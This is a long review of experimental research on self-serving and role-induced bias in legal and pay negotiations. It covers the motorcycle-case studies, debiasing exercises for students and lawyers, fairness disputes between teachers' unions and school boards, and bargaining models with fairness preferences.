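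The two sides' opinions about fairness may explain why they held out. A plaintiff who will not take less than $37,028 and a defendant who will not pay more than $19,318 cannot settle in any round, however much settling would save them. The prediction gap does not measure these opinions, only what each side expects from the judge. Psychologists had already found the same kind of disagreement about fairness where there was nothing to predict. *Creating Convergence* describes a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis in which students considered a job where one person had worked seven hours and another ten. The person who worked seven hours got $25. Students thought fair pay for the ten hours was $35.24 if they had worked them, but $30.29 if the other person had.

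### Learning the role before or after reading

The 1993 study found a correlation between impasse and the gap between the two sides' predictions. The students made their predictions before they bargained, so the impasse could not have caused the gap. But something else might have caused both. A combative student may predict a big win and also refuse to compromise. A student who has already decided to bargain hard may write down a prediction that justifies doing so. In either case, bringing the predictions closer together would not produce more settlements.

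Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, addressed this problem by varying when pairs learned their roles. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, made their forecasts and judged what was fair. Other pairs learned their roles after these steps but before bargaining. The researchers assigned pairs to the two groups at random, so combative students should have been about equally common in both. When bargaining began, all the students knew their roles and had the same information and incentives.

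| When the students learned their roles | Pairs that settled | Average prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 72% | $18,555 |
| After reading and forecasting | 94% | $6,936 |

Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached an impasse 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the other pairs. Nobody in the second group had a role when they made their forecasts, so the $6,936 difference in the second row between future plaintiffs and future defendants came from chance, not from a weaker form of the same bias.

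Because the researchers randomized the timing, the experiment supports the claim that learning the role first caused more talks to fail. The earlier experiment could not support a causal claim. The evidence that learning the role first did this by biasing the students' forecasts is weaker. Autor points out that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis controls for differences in the students' perceptions, as one would expect if bias was the link. But the researchers did not randomize the perceptions, so this evidence has the same weakness as the 1993 correlation. Students who know their role while reading can also rehearse arguments and plan a strategy, which might make them harder to bargain with even if their forecasts were neutral.

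The two groups also differed in that students who learned their roles late had already written down a neutral forecast, with money depending on its accuracy. They may have settled more often because they had read the file with an open mind, or because they felt bound by the number they had written. The researchers' hypothesis covers both possibilities, since they expected people to find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. Few litigants outside the laboratory can read the evidence with an open mind or make a neutral forecast, because a person who has been in an accident knows from the start whether he was riding the motorcycle or driving the car.

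### Selective weighing of the evidence

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review these experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. The file contains arguments for both sides, and a reader who knows she is the plaintiff gives more weight to those that help her. She then makes an honest forecast from a slanted assessment of the file. If this is right, two people can share all their evidence and still disagree because they weigh it differently.

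The idea has a well-known precedent in a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril. They showed Princeton and Dartmouth students a rough football game between the two universities and asked them to count the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the other team than that team's own supporters did.

The motorcycle experiments tested the idea more directly. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the students in the 1993 study remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other, and that each side thought a judge would find its own arguments stronger. In the 1995 experiment, the students rated 16 arguments, eight for each side, from 0 to 10 by how much importance they thought a judge would give them. These ratings are harder to interpret because the students gave them after the negotiation.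 Someone who has spent half an hour defending a position, and has perhaps just lost money by refusing to give it up, has a further reason to think it was strong.

Other experiments with assigned roles show that the distortion is hard to suppress. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and some on behalf of the student. Participants were asked to be fair and objective, but their judgments still favoured the side they worked for, and their views of the evidence shifted to fit. In their own experiment, Engel and Glockner offered participants €100 for correctly predicting the court's decision in a simulated criminal case, and the reward did not reduce the bias of those playing prosecutors and defence lawyers. The forecasts in the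 motorcycle case are therefore unlikely to be merely a bargaining pose that a bonus larger than $1 would have removed.

If the bias comes from how people process evidence, it should also vary with how they think. Stark and Milyavsky gave a simulated injury case to 468 students at twelve American law schools and measured their "need for cognitive closure", a preference for a clear answer over an ambiguous one. Students who scored high on it were more biased both in predicting the judge's decision and in saying what was fair. Someone impatient with ambiguity may settle on a view of the case early and then give the other side's points little thought. The result fits selective weighing, but the researchers measured the need for closure rather than assigning it, so other differences between the students could explain the result.

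A classroom experiment with a mock Supreme Court argument is harder to reconcile with the idea that self-serving predictions depend entirely on reading the file in a role. Spamann (2024) assigned law students to argue for one side or the other, or to sit as justices. More than half of the students arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing for the respondent, with the justices in between. But the gap between the two sides was larger when students learned their side only 30 minutes before a ten-minute argument than when they learned it five days earlier, before they had started to read about the relevant law.

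Read simply, the 1995 result suggests that the students with five days' notice should have been more biased, because they did all of their reading as advocates, but the tasks were different. A student with 30 minutes to prepare an oral argument has to search for points in favour of one side, while five days may leave enough time to come across the best points on the other. In the motorcycle case, the students who learned their roles late had already finished with the file. People may become biased by building a case for one side, whenever they do it, and reading the evidence in a known role may just be when they usually do it. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", partly because Engel and Glockner found that the bias persists after people have given up the role and have nothing left to gain from it.

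### A replication with a much smaller effect

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before studying the file still settled less often than pairs who learned them afterwards, but the difference was much smaller than the original 22 percentage points. A Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model in which it makes no difference when pairs learn their roles. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless judge their replication successful.

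The Bayesian result is less damaging than it sounds. An analysis of this kind usually compares how well the new data fit a model with no effect and a model with an effect like the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new experiment finds a difference of 5 points with a standard error of 7. The no-effect model would then predict this result about 15 times as well as a model with a 22-point effect, but a model with a 5-point effect would predict it slightly better than either. Data like these are strong evidence against an effect of the original size but provide very little evidence about whether a small one exists.

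The replication matched the original result in direction but not in size, so calling it a success is generous. The matching direction is only mildly encouraging, because an effect of zero would produce a difference in that direction about half the time. The size is what made the original result important. If knowing one's role too early keeps a fifth of all pairs from settling, it could be a leading cause of trials, but it is a minor one if it stops only a few in a hundred.

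Hippel and Hoeppner attribute the smaller effect to the tightly controlled laboratory. They may be right, since bargaining by computer removes much of what can go wrong between two people face to face. If so, part of the original effect came from how the students dealt with each other, not only from how they had read the file. A simpler explanation is that the first estimate was too high. Small experiments produce variable results, and striking results are more likely to be published and become famous.

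In their replication, Hippel and Hoeppner also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of knowing one's role early passes through each measure of bias. They found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the reduction in settlements, as the theory predicts.

This evidence is weaker than Hippel and Hoeppner may imply by calling their estimates "causal". They could randomize when people learned their roles, but not how people weighed the arguments. Treating the second link, from the weights to settlement, as causal requires assuming that nothing else, such as a stubborn temperament, affected both. If the students rated the arguments after bargaining, as in the 1995 experiment, the failed talks could also have influenced the ratings. The effect that the weighing explains is also small.

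The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for its effect on settlements. In the 1997 study, the pairs who had not listed their weaknesses had a prediction gap of $21,783, similar to the gaps in 1993 and 1995. Spamann, and separately Stark and Milyavsky, found biased predictions among law students using different cases. The evidence that removing the bias by changing the order of events leads to many more settlements comes mainly from a single experiment in 1995.

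### Overconfidence without a judge

Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, manipulated beliefs in another way. They gave 190 people, mostly students, at the University of Lausanne a 46-question general-knowledge quiz. Half took an easy version and half took a hard one. People who find a quiz easy tend to forget that everyone else found it easy too, so they overestimate their rank, while people who struggle underestimate it. In groups of about 24, those who took the easy quiz placed themselves on average about two ranks too high, and those who took the hard quiz about 1.6 ranks too low.

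The researchers then formed random pairs. A pair had 39 Swiss francs to divide if its average rank was in the better half of its group, and 20 if it was not. Each person learned how much the pair had earned and which of the two had done better, but not by how much. They said what division a neutral arbitrator would think fair, and then had ten minutes to exchange proposals over a computer network. If they could not agree, both got nothing.

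Talks failed in seven of the 47 pairs who had taken the easy quiz (15%) and two of the 48 pairs who had taken the hard one (4%). The difference is only five pairs and is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.076). All seven failures after the easy quiz occurred among pairs with the smaller sum to divide.

| Quiz and sum to divide | Pairs | Sum of the two "fair" shares | Average concession | Talks that failed |
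|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 20 francs | 25 | 115% | 6% | 28% |
| Easy, 39 francs | 22 | 116% | 16% | 0% |
| Hard, 20 francs | 20 | 106% | 8% | 5% |
| Hard, 39 francs | 28 | 109% | 9% | 4% |

The third column adds together the shares that the two partners each think it fair to keep. If the total is above 100%, they cannot both get what they consider fair. Confidence raised the total, as Colzani and Santos-Pinto expected. But after the easy quiz, the total was almost the same for large and small sums, and so were the students' overestimates of their own rank relative to their partner's. Inflated claims alone therefore cannot explain why 28% of one group failed to agree and nobody in the other did.

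Colzani and Santos-Pinto point to concessions, the amount by which people came down from their opening demands as a share of the money. Overconfident pairs conceded a lot when the sum was large and little when it was small. Part of this pattern arises because the paper records a concession of zero for everyone whose talks failed. If one leaves those people out, the average in the first row rises from 6% to between 8% and 9%, about the same as after the hard quiz. Overconfident people then stand out for how readily they gave way when there were 39 francs to share, and more than half of those pairs split the money equally. The size of the sum was also not random, because pairs with 20 francs had done worse on the quiz, but Colzani and Santos-Pinto argue that differences in the pairs' ranks do not explain the result.

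The students in Lausanne knew that each would get nothing if they failed to agree, so their reservation values in money were zero and the bargaining range was the whole sum. Nobody could be too optimistic about the fallback. Confidence affected what they thought they deserved, and the pairs who failed preferred nothing to a share they considered too small. A plaintiff in the motorcycle case who turns down $25,000 may likewise be insulted by the offer, but she may also simply expect the judge to give her more.

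The overconfidence also differs from the usual self-serving bias because it depended on the difficulty of the questions, and people underrated their performance on the hard quiz. Each person judged from private experience of taking the quiz, whereas the plaintiff and the defendant had read the same 27 pages. Even after the hard quiz, the shares that partners thought fair for themselves added up to 108% of the money on average, so people who underrated their performance still thought they deserved more than their partners were willing to grant them.

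## Attempts to remove the bias from disputants and lawyers

Litigants know which side they are on before they read any evidence, so a practical remedy has to work on people who are already partisan. Telling them to be fair seems to do little, but having them write down the weaknesses in their own case has worked better, at least with students.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues took the treatment in their 1997 study from research on other errors of judgment. Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions when they have to write down reasons they might be wrong. If litigants overrate their case because they neglect the evidence against it, the same exercise should help them.

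In 23 of the 49 pairs of MBA students who bargained over the motorcycle case, both students received a note saying that disputants often overlook their own weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge. It added that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect and higher than defendants expect, and asked the students to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
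|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average rounds to settle (failure counts as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average joint legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average prediction gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the exercise, and only one failed with it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. A rough 95% interval for the increase in the settlement rate is 10 to 50 percentage points.

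It is also unclear how the exercise worked. Pairs with larger prediction gaps tended to negotiate for longer, but only among the untreated pairs, and Babcock and colleagues suggest that the exercise reduced the effect of disagreement as well as the bias. Their standard errors support this, since they imply that the gaps in individual pairs had a standard deviation of about $29,000 with the exercise and $20,000 without it. The two forecasts in a typical treated pair were therefore about as far apart as in an untreated one, but the plaintiff's was now almost as likely to be the lower of the two as the higher. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the plaintiff still expected at least $20,000 more than the defendant did in about seven of the 23 treated pairs, yet 22 of the 23 settled. Perhaps students who had just written out the weaknesses in their case trusted their forecasts less, or felt more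 willing to concede.

Some students may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Babcock and colleagues discuss this risk for the untreated students, who might have exaggerated their partisanship because they thought the role called for it. They argue that everyone had a reason to bargain seriously because grades were at stake.

The treated students seem more likely to have changed their forecasts without thinking about the evidence. In *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, Frenkel and Stark (2015) call the note these students read "highly suggestive" and print a longer version of it from the original case materials. That version says that in earlier experiments plaintiffs' forecasts and ideas of a fair settlement were typically $20,000 above defendants', and warns that pairs who disagree widely about fairness are more likely to end up in court. Plaintiffs could have lowered their forecasts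 by $10,000, and defendants raised theirs by the same amount, just because of the note. If everyone had done so, the average gap would have fallen from about $21,800 to about $1,800.

The exercise is attractive for courts because it costs almost nothing. American federal judges can already order litigants to attend a settlement conference, and could ask for the lists there. In the experiment, neither the opponent nor the judge saw what a student had written, so students had no tactical reason to leave out an embarrassing weakness.

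### Warnings and reminders

In earlier work with the motorcycle case, the researchers only told students about the bias. According to Babcock and colleagues, this changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. The students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A warning taken this way may even do harm by giving each side another reason to dismiss the other's estimate.

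Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would remove the bias either. A litigant could blame the judges for disappointing results, so she would have to go to trial many times and do worse than she expected before she suspected her own judgment.

An experiment on opinions about capital punishment, which Frenkel and Stark describe, shows more closely what a general appeal to fairness lacks. Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. With no special instructions, people became more convinced of what they already believed. The same happened when the researchers asked them to be as objective and unbiased as possible. People polarized much less if they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way had it reached the opposite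 result. (A later dissertation repeated the test, but its effect on opinions about capital punishment was not statistically significant.)

Lawyers who want to advise a client honestly may appeal to their own objectivity by reminding themselves to stop being advocates for a moment. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested such a reminder in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, with 391 law students over six semesters. The share of students who predicted a win for the government, the petitioner, was 30 percentage points higher (give or take 11) among those arguing for the government than among those arguing for the respondent.

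In the last two semesters, a random half of the students saw a message before they made their prediction. It reminded the advocates that they had been playing a role and asked for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The difference between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the message and 31 points among those who had also learned their role in class but did not see it. This is weak evidence that reminders are useless, because only 51 advocates saw the message and the margin of error on the 26 points is also 26 points. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a reminder's effect even if it halved the bias.

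The students do seem to have read the message, since in those two semesters 42% of those who saw it predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Spamann suggests they took neutrality to mean roughly even odds. That would shift both sides' predictions in the same direction and leave the disagreement between them unchanged.

### Predictions move but ideas of fairness do not

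Litigants may also disagree about what they deserve, and correcting their forecasts may not change that. Stark and Milyavsky had 468 law students act as lawyers for the two sides in the motorcycle case, and asked each to predict the award and then to say what settlement would be fair "irrespective of the judge's award". The 1997 study had asked what a neutral third party would consider fair, which is closer to asking for another forecast.

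Half of the students received the 1997 note, minus a sentence that Stark and Milyavsky thought too suggestive, and listed the weaknesses in their client's case. (The sums are half as large again as in the original experiments, to allow for inflation.)

| Plaintiff's lawyers' average minus defendant's lawyers' average | No exercise | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
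| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The evidence that the exercise corrected the predictions is only suggestive. Without the exercise, the students' predictions were only slightly biased, and the $8,172 gap is not significant at the usual level (p = 0.07). The fall of about $11,200 has a standard error of roughly $6,200. Stark and Milyavsky have firmer evidence that the exercise affected predictions more than judgments of fairness (p = 0.021).

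The students' lists suggest why. One student on the defendant's side wrote that the defendant's poor memory of the day undermined the claim that drink had not impaired him. One on the plaintiff's side noted that the plaintiff had not seen a doctor until months after the accident. These weaknesses are good reasons to expect less from a judge, but a lawyer can accept them and still feel that an injured client deserves more than the judge will award.

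If the exercise does not change ideas of fairness, its success in 1997 is harder to explain. Stark and Milyavsky point out that in the original 1993 experiment, disagreement about fairness predicted impasse even better than the prediction gap did. The 1997 article gives no results for fairness, and Stark and Milyavsky did not study the negotiations that followed in class. The 1997 exercise may have changed the students' ideas of fairness too, since its note discussed fairness and its question encouraged a neutral answer. Or the students may have kept their ideas of fairness but stopped insisting on them once they saw how badly a trial could go.

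Stark and Milyavsky suggest that people might revise their ideas of fairness if they had to imagine the dispute from the other side. For example, a defendant's lawyer could be asked to think of an innocent reason why the plaintiff waited so long to see a doctor. They did not test this, but people in other experiments claimed less for themselves after considering what others had contributed to a shared task. But less biased opinions may not lead to more generous behaviour. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, which Stark and Milyavsky also cite, Nicholas Epley and colleagues report that people who considered others' viewpoints judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves but then took more.

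### Practising lawyers with cases of their own

The students had known their cases for about an hour and had little to lose. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tried a similar exercise on 481 American lawyers, each with a real case due for trial within a year. The lawyers named the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated their chance of achieving it. Before the estimate, the researchers asked 212 of them for reasons they might fail.

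Average confidence was 64.3% in both groups, but the lawyers reached their goals in about 57% of cases. This null result is more informative than Spamann's because the sample was much larger. The difference in average confidence has a standard error of about two points, so the exercise probably did not remove more than half of the overconfidence.

Eighteen lawyers would not give any reason why they might fail. Those who gave reasons mostly began with the facts of the case, or with judges and juries. Only 3.2% began with the skill or preparation of lawyers, including their own.

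Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers resist the exercise because they have more invested in a real case. Frenkel and Stark suggest instead that the comparison was blurred because many lawyers in the comparison group also had to give reasons. But those lawyers gave their reasons only after making their estimates, so this cannot explain why the two groups were equally confident. A better explanation is that the lawyers had worked on their cases for months and already knew the weaknesses, whereas a student who has read a file once, as a partisan, may have overlooked them.

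Another study of legal advisers, by Mihael Jeklic of King's College London, is no more encouraging. Jeklic called their bias "resistant to debiasing interventions" in the study's title. A litigator turned mediator discusses the study in the Mondaq article *Do Lawyers Experience Unconscious Bias in Evaluating Client Positions*.

### What each treatment asks of a person

Someone who already believes she is being fair can agree with a warning or a reminder and change nothing. A request to list weaknesses is harder to satisfy without thinking about the evidence. Mark Schweizer's treatment, which Spamann summarizes, is also hard to complete without doing so. Participants separately estimated each probability in a Bayesian calculation, then saw what their estimates implied. This eliminated the bias.

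It is tempting to conclude that people have to do the work themselves, but the experiments differ in another respect.

| Participants | Warned about the bias? | Listed weaknesses? | Less biased forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the earlier motorcycle experiments | Yes | No | No |
| Spamann's law students | Only reminded of their role | No | Not detectably |
| MBA students in 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
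| Stark and Milyavsky's law students | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Practising lawyers | No | Yes | No |

Forecasts improved where people received a warning and also made a list. Perhaps neither works alone, because people need the warning to see that they should adjust and the list to see what to adjust for. If so, the lawyers failed to improve because nobody had warned them, rather than because they were more heavily invested in the case. The experiments with general-knowledge questions are evidence against this explanation, since listing reasons helped without any warning about partisanship, but people have no side to defend in a quiz. None of these researchers varied the warning and the list separately in the same dispute, so we don't know how much each contributes.

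### Legal training and mediation training

Law schools claim to teach objectivity in a more lasting way. Anthony Kronman, a former dean of Yale Law School, argued that students who spend years asking whether judges decided cases rightly learn to set their sympathies aside. This is hard to check with practising lawyers because they choose their clients, so a lawyer who thinks her side is right may have taken the case for that reason.

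Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied moot-court competitions at four American law schools, where students do not choose their side and so cannot pick the one they already favour. Spamann reports that the typical student had spent more than 30 hours on the case, ample time to learn the other side's best arguments. Yet students overwhelmingly thought the legal merits favoured their own side.

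Eigen and Listokin found that more overconfident students did worse, in the opinion of their legal writing instructors. Overconfidence may not have caused the poor work, since a student who misunderstands the law is likely to overrate the case and to argue it badly. But the result does not support the argument that lawyers should cultivate the bias because believing in a case helps them argue it.

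Frenkel and Stark think training as a mediator might succeed where ordinary legal training fails. A mediator has no stake in the terms of a deal, has to take both accounts of a dispute seriously, and often tells each party in private what is wrong with its case. Mediators therefore routinely do what the students in the 1997 experiment did once.

Their main evidence comes from a study by Randall Kiser and colleagues of more than 2,000 California cases that went to trial. Kiser and colleagues counted it as an error when a party rejected a settlement offer and then did no better in court. In personal-injury cases, plaintiffs made this error 53.2% of the time overall, but 45.2% of the time when their lawyers also worked as mediators. For defendants, the figures were 26.3% and 16.8%. The lawyers' years of experience and law school rankings made no appreciable difference.

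These figures are an imperfect measure of bias. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $100,000 may sensibly refuse $20,000, even though she has a 60% chance of ending up with less. Clients also make the final decision, and some want a public trial more than the money. The study also leaves out every case that settled, so if mediators persuade more clients to accept good offers, the cases they take to trial may differ from those of other lawyers.

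Even if lawyers who mediate judge cases better, their training may not be the reason. Open-minded lawyers may be more likely to become mediators, and careful clients may be more likely to hire such lawyers. Skills learned in one setting often don't carry over to another, and a mediator who goes back to representing clients again has a side to favour. Frenkel and Stark, who both teach mediation, accept these difficulties and admit that they may have confirmation bias themselves.

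## Teachers' pay talks and disagreement about what is fair

When law students in Stark and Milyavsky's study listed the weaknesses of their own case, their forecasts seemed to become less partisan, but their ideas of a fair settlement did not. Ideas of fairness may matter even more in pay talks, where each side argues from what similar workers earn elsewhere and can choose which workers to count as similar. Bazerman and Farber had already concluded from evidence on arbitration that conflicting forecasts cannot fully explain why unions and employers fail to agree.

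### Which districts count as comparable

Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, looked for this problem among real negotiators by asking the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards across Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable to their own. According to an article in Scientific American, the answer matters because people find it hard to judge a sum by itself, so they compare it with what others get and feel cheated if others get more.

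Babcock and colleagues predicted that teachers in the districts that a union named would earn more than those in the districts that its school board named, and that strikes would be more common where this pay gap was larger. They combined the survey with data on contract negotiations and report that the data supported both predictions.

This evidence comes from people who bargain for a living, but it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. Autor notes that the answers may be strategic. A union president who has spent months citing well-paid neighbours has reason to give a researcher the same list. The difference between the two sides' lists would then measure how aggressively they bargain, which could predict strikes even if neither side was biased.

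Autor also says a third factor might explain the pattern. For example, in a district between a rich suburb and a poor town, each side can reasonably defend its own list, and pay may also be harder to agree on for other reasons. The presidents were also not randomly assigned to their roles. People who think teachers are underpaid are probably more likely to lead a union, and people who worry about taxes may be more likely to join a school board, so the two groups could have drawn up different lists even before they held office.

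The lists may reflect forecasts as well as ideas of fairness. Greenbaum, of Ohio State University, found evidence that salaries in nearby, financially similar Pennsylvania districts directly influence what a district pays. A president who names well-paid districts may therefore both consider a generous contract fair and expect to get one.

### How a fairness dispute differs from a forecast dispute

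In a forecast dispute, the parties disagree about what will happen if the talks fail. Evidence can bring their forecasts together, and the outcome eventually shows whose was closer. The outcome cannot settle a fairness dispute, because the parties disagree about what each of them deserves, and they may do so even when they agree completely about what will happen.

Suppose a union and a school board are negotiating a raise. Both know that if the talks fail, the teachers will strike and an arbitrator will then award $1,000 per teacher. The strike will cost each side the equivalent of $300 per teacher. The union would end up with $700 and the board would lose $1,300, so both would be better off with any raise between those figures. But the union thinks $1,200 is fair, based on its list of districts, and the board thinks $900 is fair, based on its own list.

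If each side refuses any raise worse for it than the one it considers fair, they cannot agree. Each would have done better to accept the other's idea of a fair raise, since the union ends up with $700 after turning down $900, and the board bears a cost of $1,300 after refusing to pay $1,200.

A forecast dispute rules out a deal only if the gap between the two estimates exceeds the joint cost of the strike, $600. In this dispute about fairness, any gap rules out a deal, and making the strike more expensive would not help. The least the union will accept is not the value of its fallback, as it would be if the union cared only about money.

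In a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, which Thompson and Loewenstein describe, two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets. The tickets determined each person's chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one and $5 for the other. They had nothing to forecast, but they could appeal to two rules of fairness. Equal chances meant 50 tickets each, while equal expected winnings meant 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. Each argued for the rule that favoured them, and talks failed more often when the $5 player knew both prizes.

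### Why bias alone may leave room for a deal

The union in the example oddly rejects $900 as unfair and then gets $700, which is worse by its own standard. In *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, Kohnz (2006) instead assumes that people dislike an unfair fallback as much as an unfair deal, and finds that bias alone never prevents agreement under this assumption.

In her model, one person proposes a division of a prize worth 1 and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, they get their fallbacks, ω₁ and ω₂, which both know and which add up to less than 1. Person i considers the shares xᵢ and xⱼ fair if

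xᵢ − xⱼ = γᵢ(ωᵢ − ωⱼ).

The number γᵢ expresses how much a better fallback should count. If it is 0, an equal split is fair whatever the fallbacks are. If it is 1, each person should get their own fallback plus half of what remains. Kohnz calls a person biased if her own rule gives her more than the other person's rule would. Let dᵢ be the amount by which xᵢ − xⱼ exceeds the fair difference. Person i's satisfaction is then

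uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(−dᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(dᵢ, 0),

where αᵢ measures how much she minds getting less than is fair and βᵢ how much she minds getting more.

Suppose the prize is $100. The proposer has no fallback and thinks an equal split is fair. The responder has a fallback of $20 and thinks he should get $60. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.3 for both. The responder accepts anything from $40 up, and the proposer would rather give him as much as $80 than let the talks fail. She would go that high because she also finds the fallback unfair, since it gives him $20 and her nothing. Kohnz proves that some split is acceptable to both whenever the fallbacks add up to no more than the prize, which is the same condition as for people who care only about money.

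Talks can still fail if the proposer does not realise that her view is biased. If she assumes that the responder also considers an equal split fair, she calculates that he will accept $32 and offers that, but he refuses. When each knows how much the other minds unfairness, talks fail only if the proposer is both biased and unaware of it, and therefore offers less than the minimum the responder will accept. She underestimates that minimum if he has the better fallback and her γ is below 1, or if she has the better fallback and her γ is above 1.

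Her underestimate leads him to reject her offer in two cases. In the first, she does not much mind getting more than her fair share (her β is below ½), so she offers the least she thinks he will accept. In the second, even the share she considers fair for him is worth less to him than his fallback. In the example, a more generous proposer, with a β above ½, would offer $50 and he would accept.

Kohnz points out that the result could change if people judged fairness differently when talks fail. They may well do so, since a union leader can blame the arbitrator for a poor award but has to defend a poor deal she signed. The model also allows only one offer. In longer talks, the proposer would learn from a refusal that she had misjudged the responder and could raise her offer, so her mistake might only delay the deal.

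The experiments that Kohnz cites are consistent with her explanation but don't rule out others. Knez and Camerer found that people with unequal fallbacks rejected 45% to 48% of offers, compared with around 20% in similar games without fallbacks. Some proposers may have misjudged what the responders thought fair, but responders also lose less by refusing an offer when they have a fallback.

### Simulated strikes

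Thompson and Loewenstein measured how long negotiators took to agree. In their first experiment, 21 pairs of MBA students played the union and management of a small steel company. Both sides read the same five-page case and wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. They then exchanged written wage offers without speaking. Each exchange counted as a day. If they had not agreed after two days, a strike began, and its daily cost to both sides rose as it continued.

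Students on the union side thought $10.61 an hour was fair, and those on the management side thought $10.46. The 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, which cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million. In a typical strike, each side therefore lost more than it would have by agreeing at the start to the wage the other side thought was fair.

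Strikes lasted about 1.4 days longer for every 10 cents of difference between the wages that the two students in a pair considered fair. But the same estimate implies that a pair who agreed on the fair wage would still have a strike of 5.4 days, so the average disagreement accounts for only two days of the 7.4-day average strike. Because the students couldn't talk to each other, they may have spent the rest of the time testing each other's resolve.

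The second experiment was a salary dispute between a teachers' union and a board of education, with 180 participants. Both sides knew what each salary and each day of striking was worth to the other. Before bargaining, teachers thought a fair salary was about $25,250, and board members thought it was $24,895. Pairs who disagreed more again had longer strikes. The correlation was 0.50 when people judged fairness before bargaining, but close to zero when they judged it afterwards.

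Half of the pairs also read about events of the past year, such as larger classes and a new benefit for teachers' tuition. Other readers had rated this material as neutral. It raised the salary that teachers thought fair by about $150 but had no clear effect on the board's view. Only 22% of these pairs settled at the midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43% of the other pairs. Thompson and Loewenstein warn that more information can "throw fuel on the fires of dispute". However, the pairs with more information did not strike for longer, so the experiment shows only that extra information can widen disagreement about fairness.

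Unequal strike costs also had an unexpected effect, since the researchers had predicted the least disagreement when both sides faced the same costs.

| Who bore the higher strike costs | Difference between the two fair salaries |
|---|---|
| The board, by 50% | $404 |
| Neither side | $217 |
| The teachers, by 50% | $164 |

Inequality itself therefore did not widen the disagreement. Perhaps the teachers thought they deserved more when they had the advantage, but that would not explain why the board did not do the same.

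Since both sides had the same information and the experiment assigned their roles, the difference between the salaries they considered fair is good evidence of self-serving bias. The cause may differ from the one Babcock and Loewenstein proposed for the motorcycle case. After bargaining, participants remembered an average of 4.2 facts that supported their own side and 3.5 that supported the other, but they did not rate the facts supporting their own side as more important.

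### Claims that can no longer all be met

A company in trouble may have promised its staff more than it can now pay. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, created this situation with 45 pairs of students in Vienna. Partners took the same general-knowledge quiz, which gave the better performer a claim to 1,660 points of salary and the other a claim to 830. They had a one-in-twelve chance of receiving these sums. Otherwise the budget shrank to 2,050 points, and they had 15 minutes to agree, by computer, on how to divide it, and got nothing if they failed.

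The claims were no longer binding, and the partners were in equal bargaining positions. Two obvious solutions were an equal split and a split in proportion to the claims, which would give the quiz winner two-thirds. Asked what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, winners gave themselves 64.0% on average, and losers gave the winners 61.6%. This difference is small and only weakly significant (p = 0.078). Most losers accepted that the winner deserved more, and the average agreement gave the winner 60.5%.

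Partners still disagreed because opinions varied within each group, with a standard deviation between 6 and 7 points among both winners and losers. Differences between randomly matched partners would therefore have a standard deviation of about 9 points, much larger than the 2.4-point gap between the average winner and the average loser. Most of the disagreement in this experiment thus looks like sincere disagreement about principles, although some people may also have been more biased than others.

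These disagreements slowed the talks. Among pairs who reached a deal, those whose fair shares added up to more than 100% took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 seconds for the rest. Pairs who disagreed more also made smaller and later concessions. There is much weaker evidence that they failed to reach a deal more often. Only seven pairs reached an impasse. Their views of fairness were further apart on average (4.8 points, against 2 for the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

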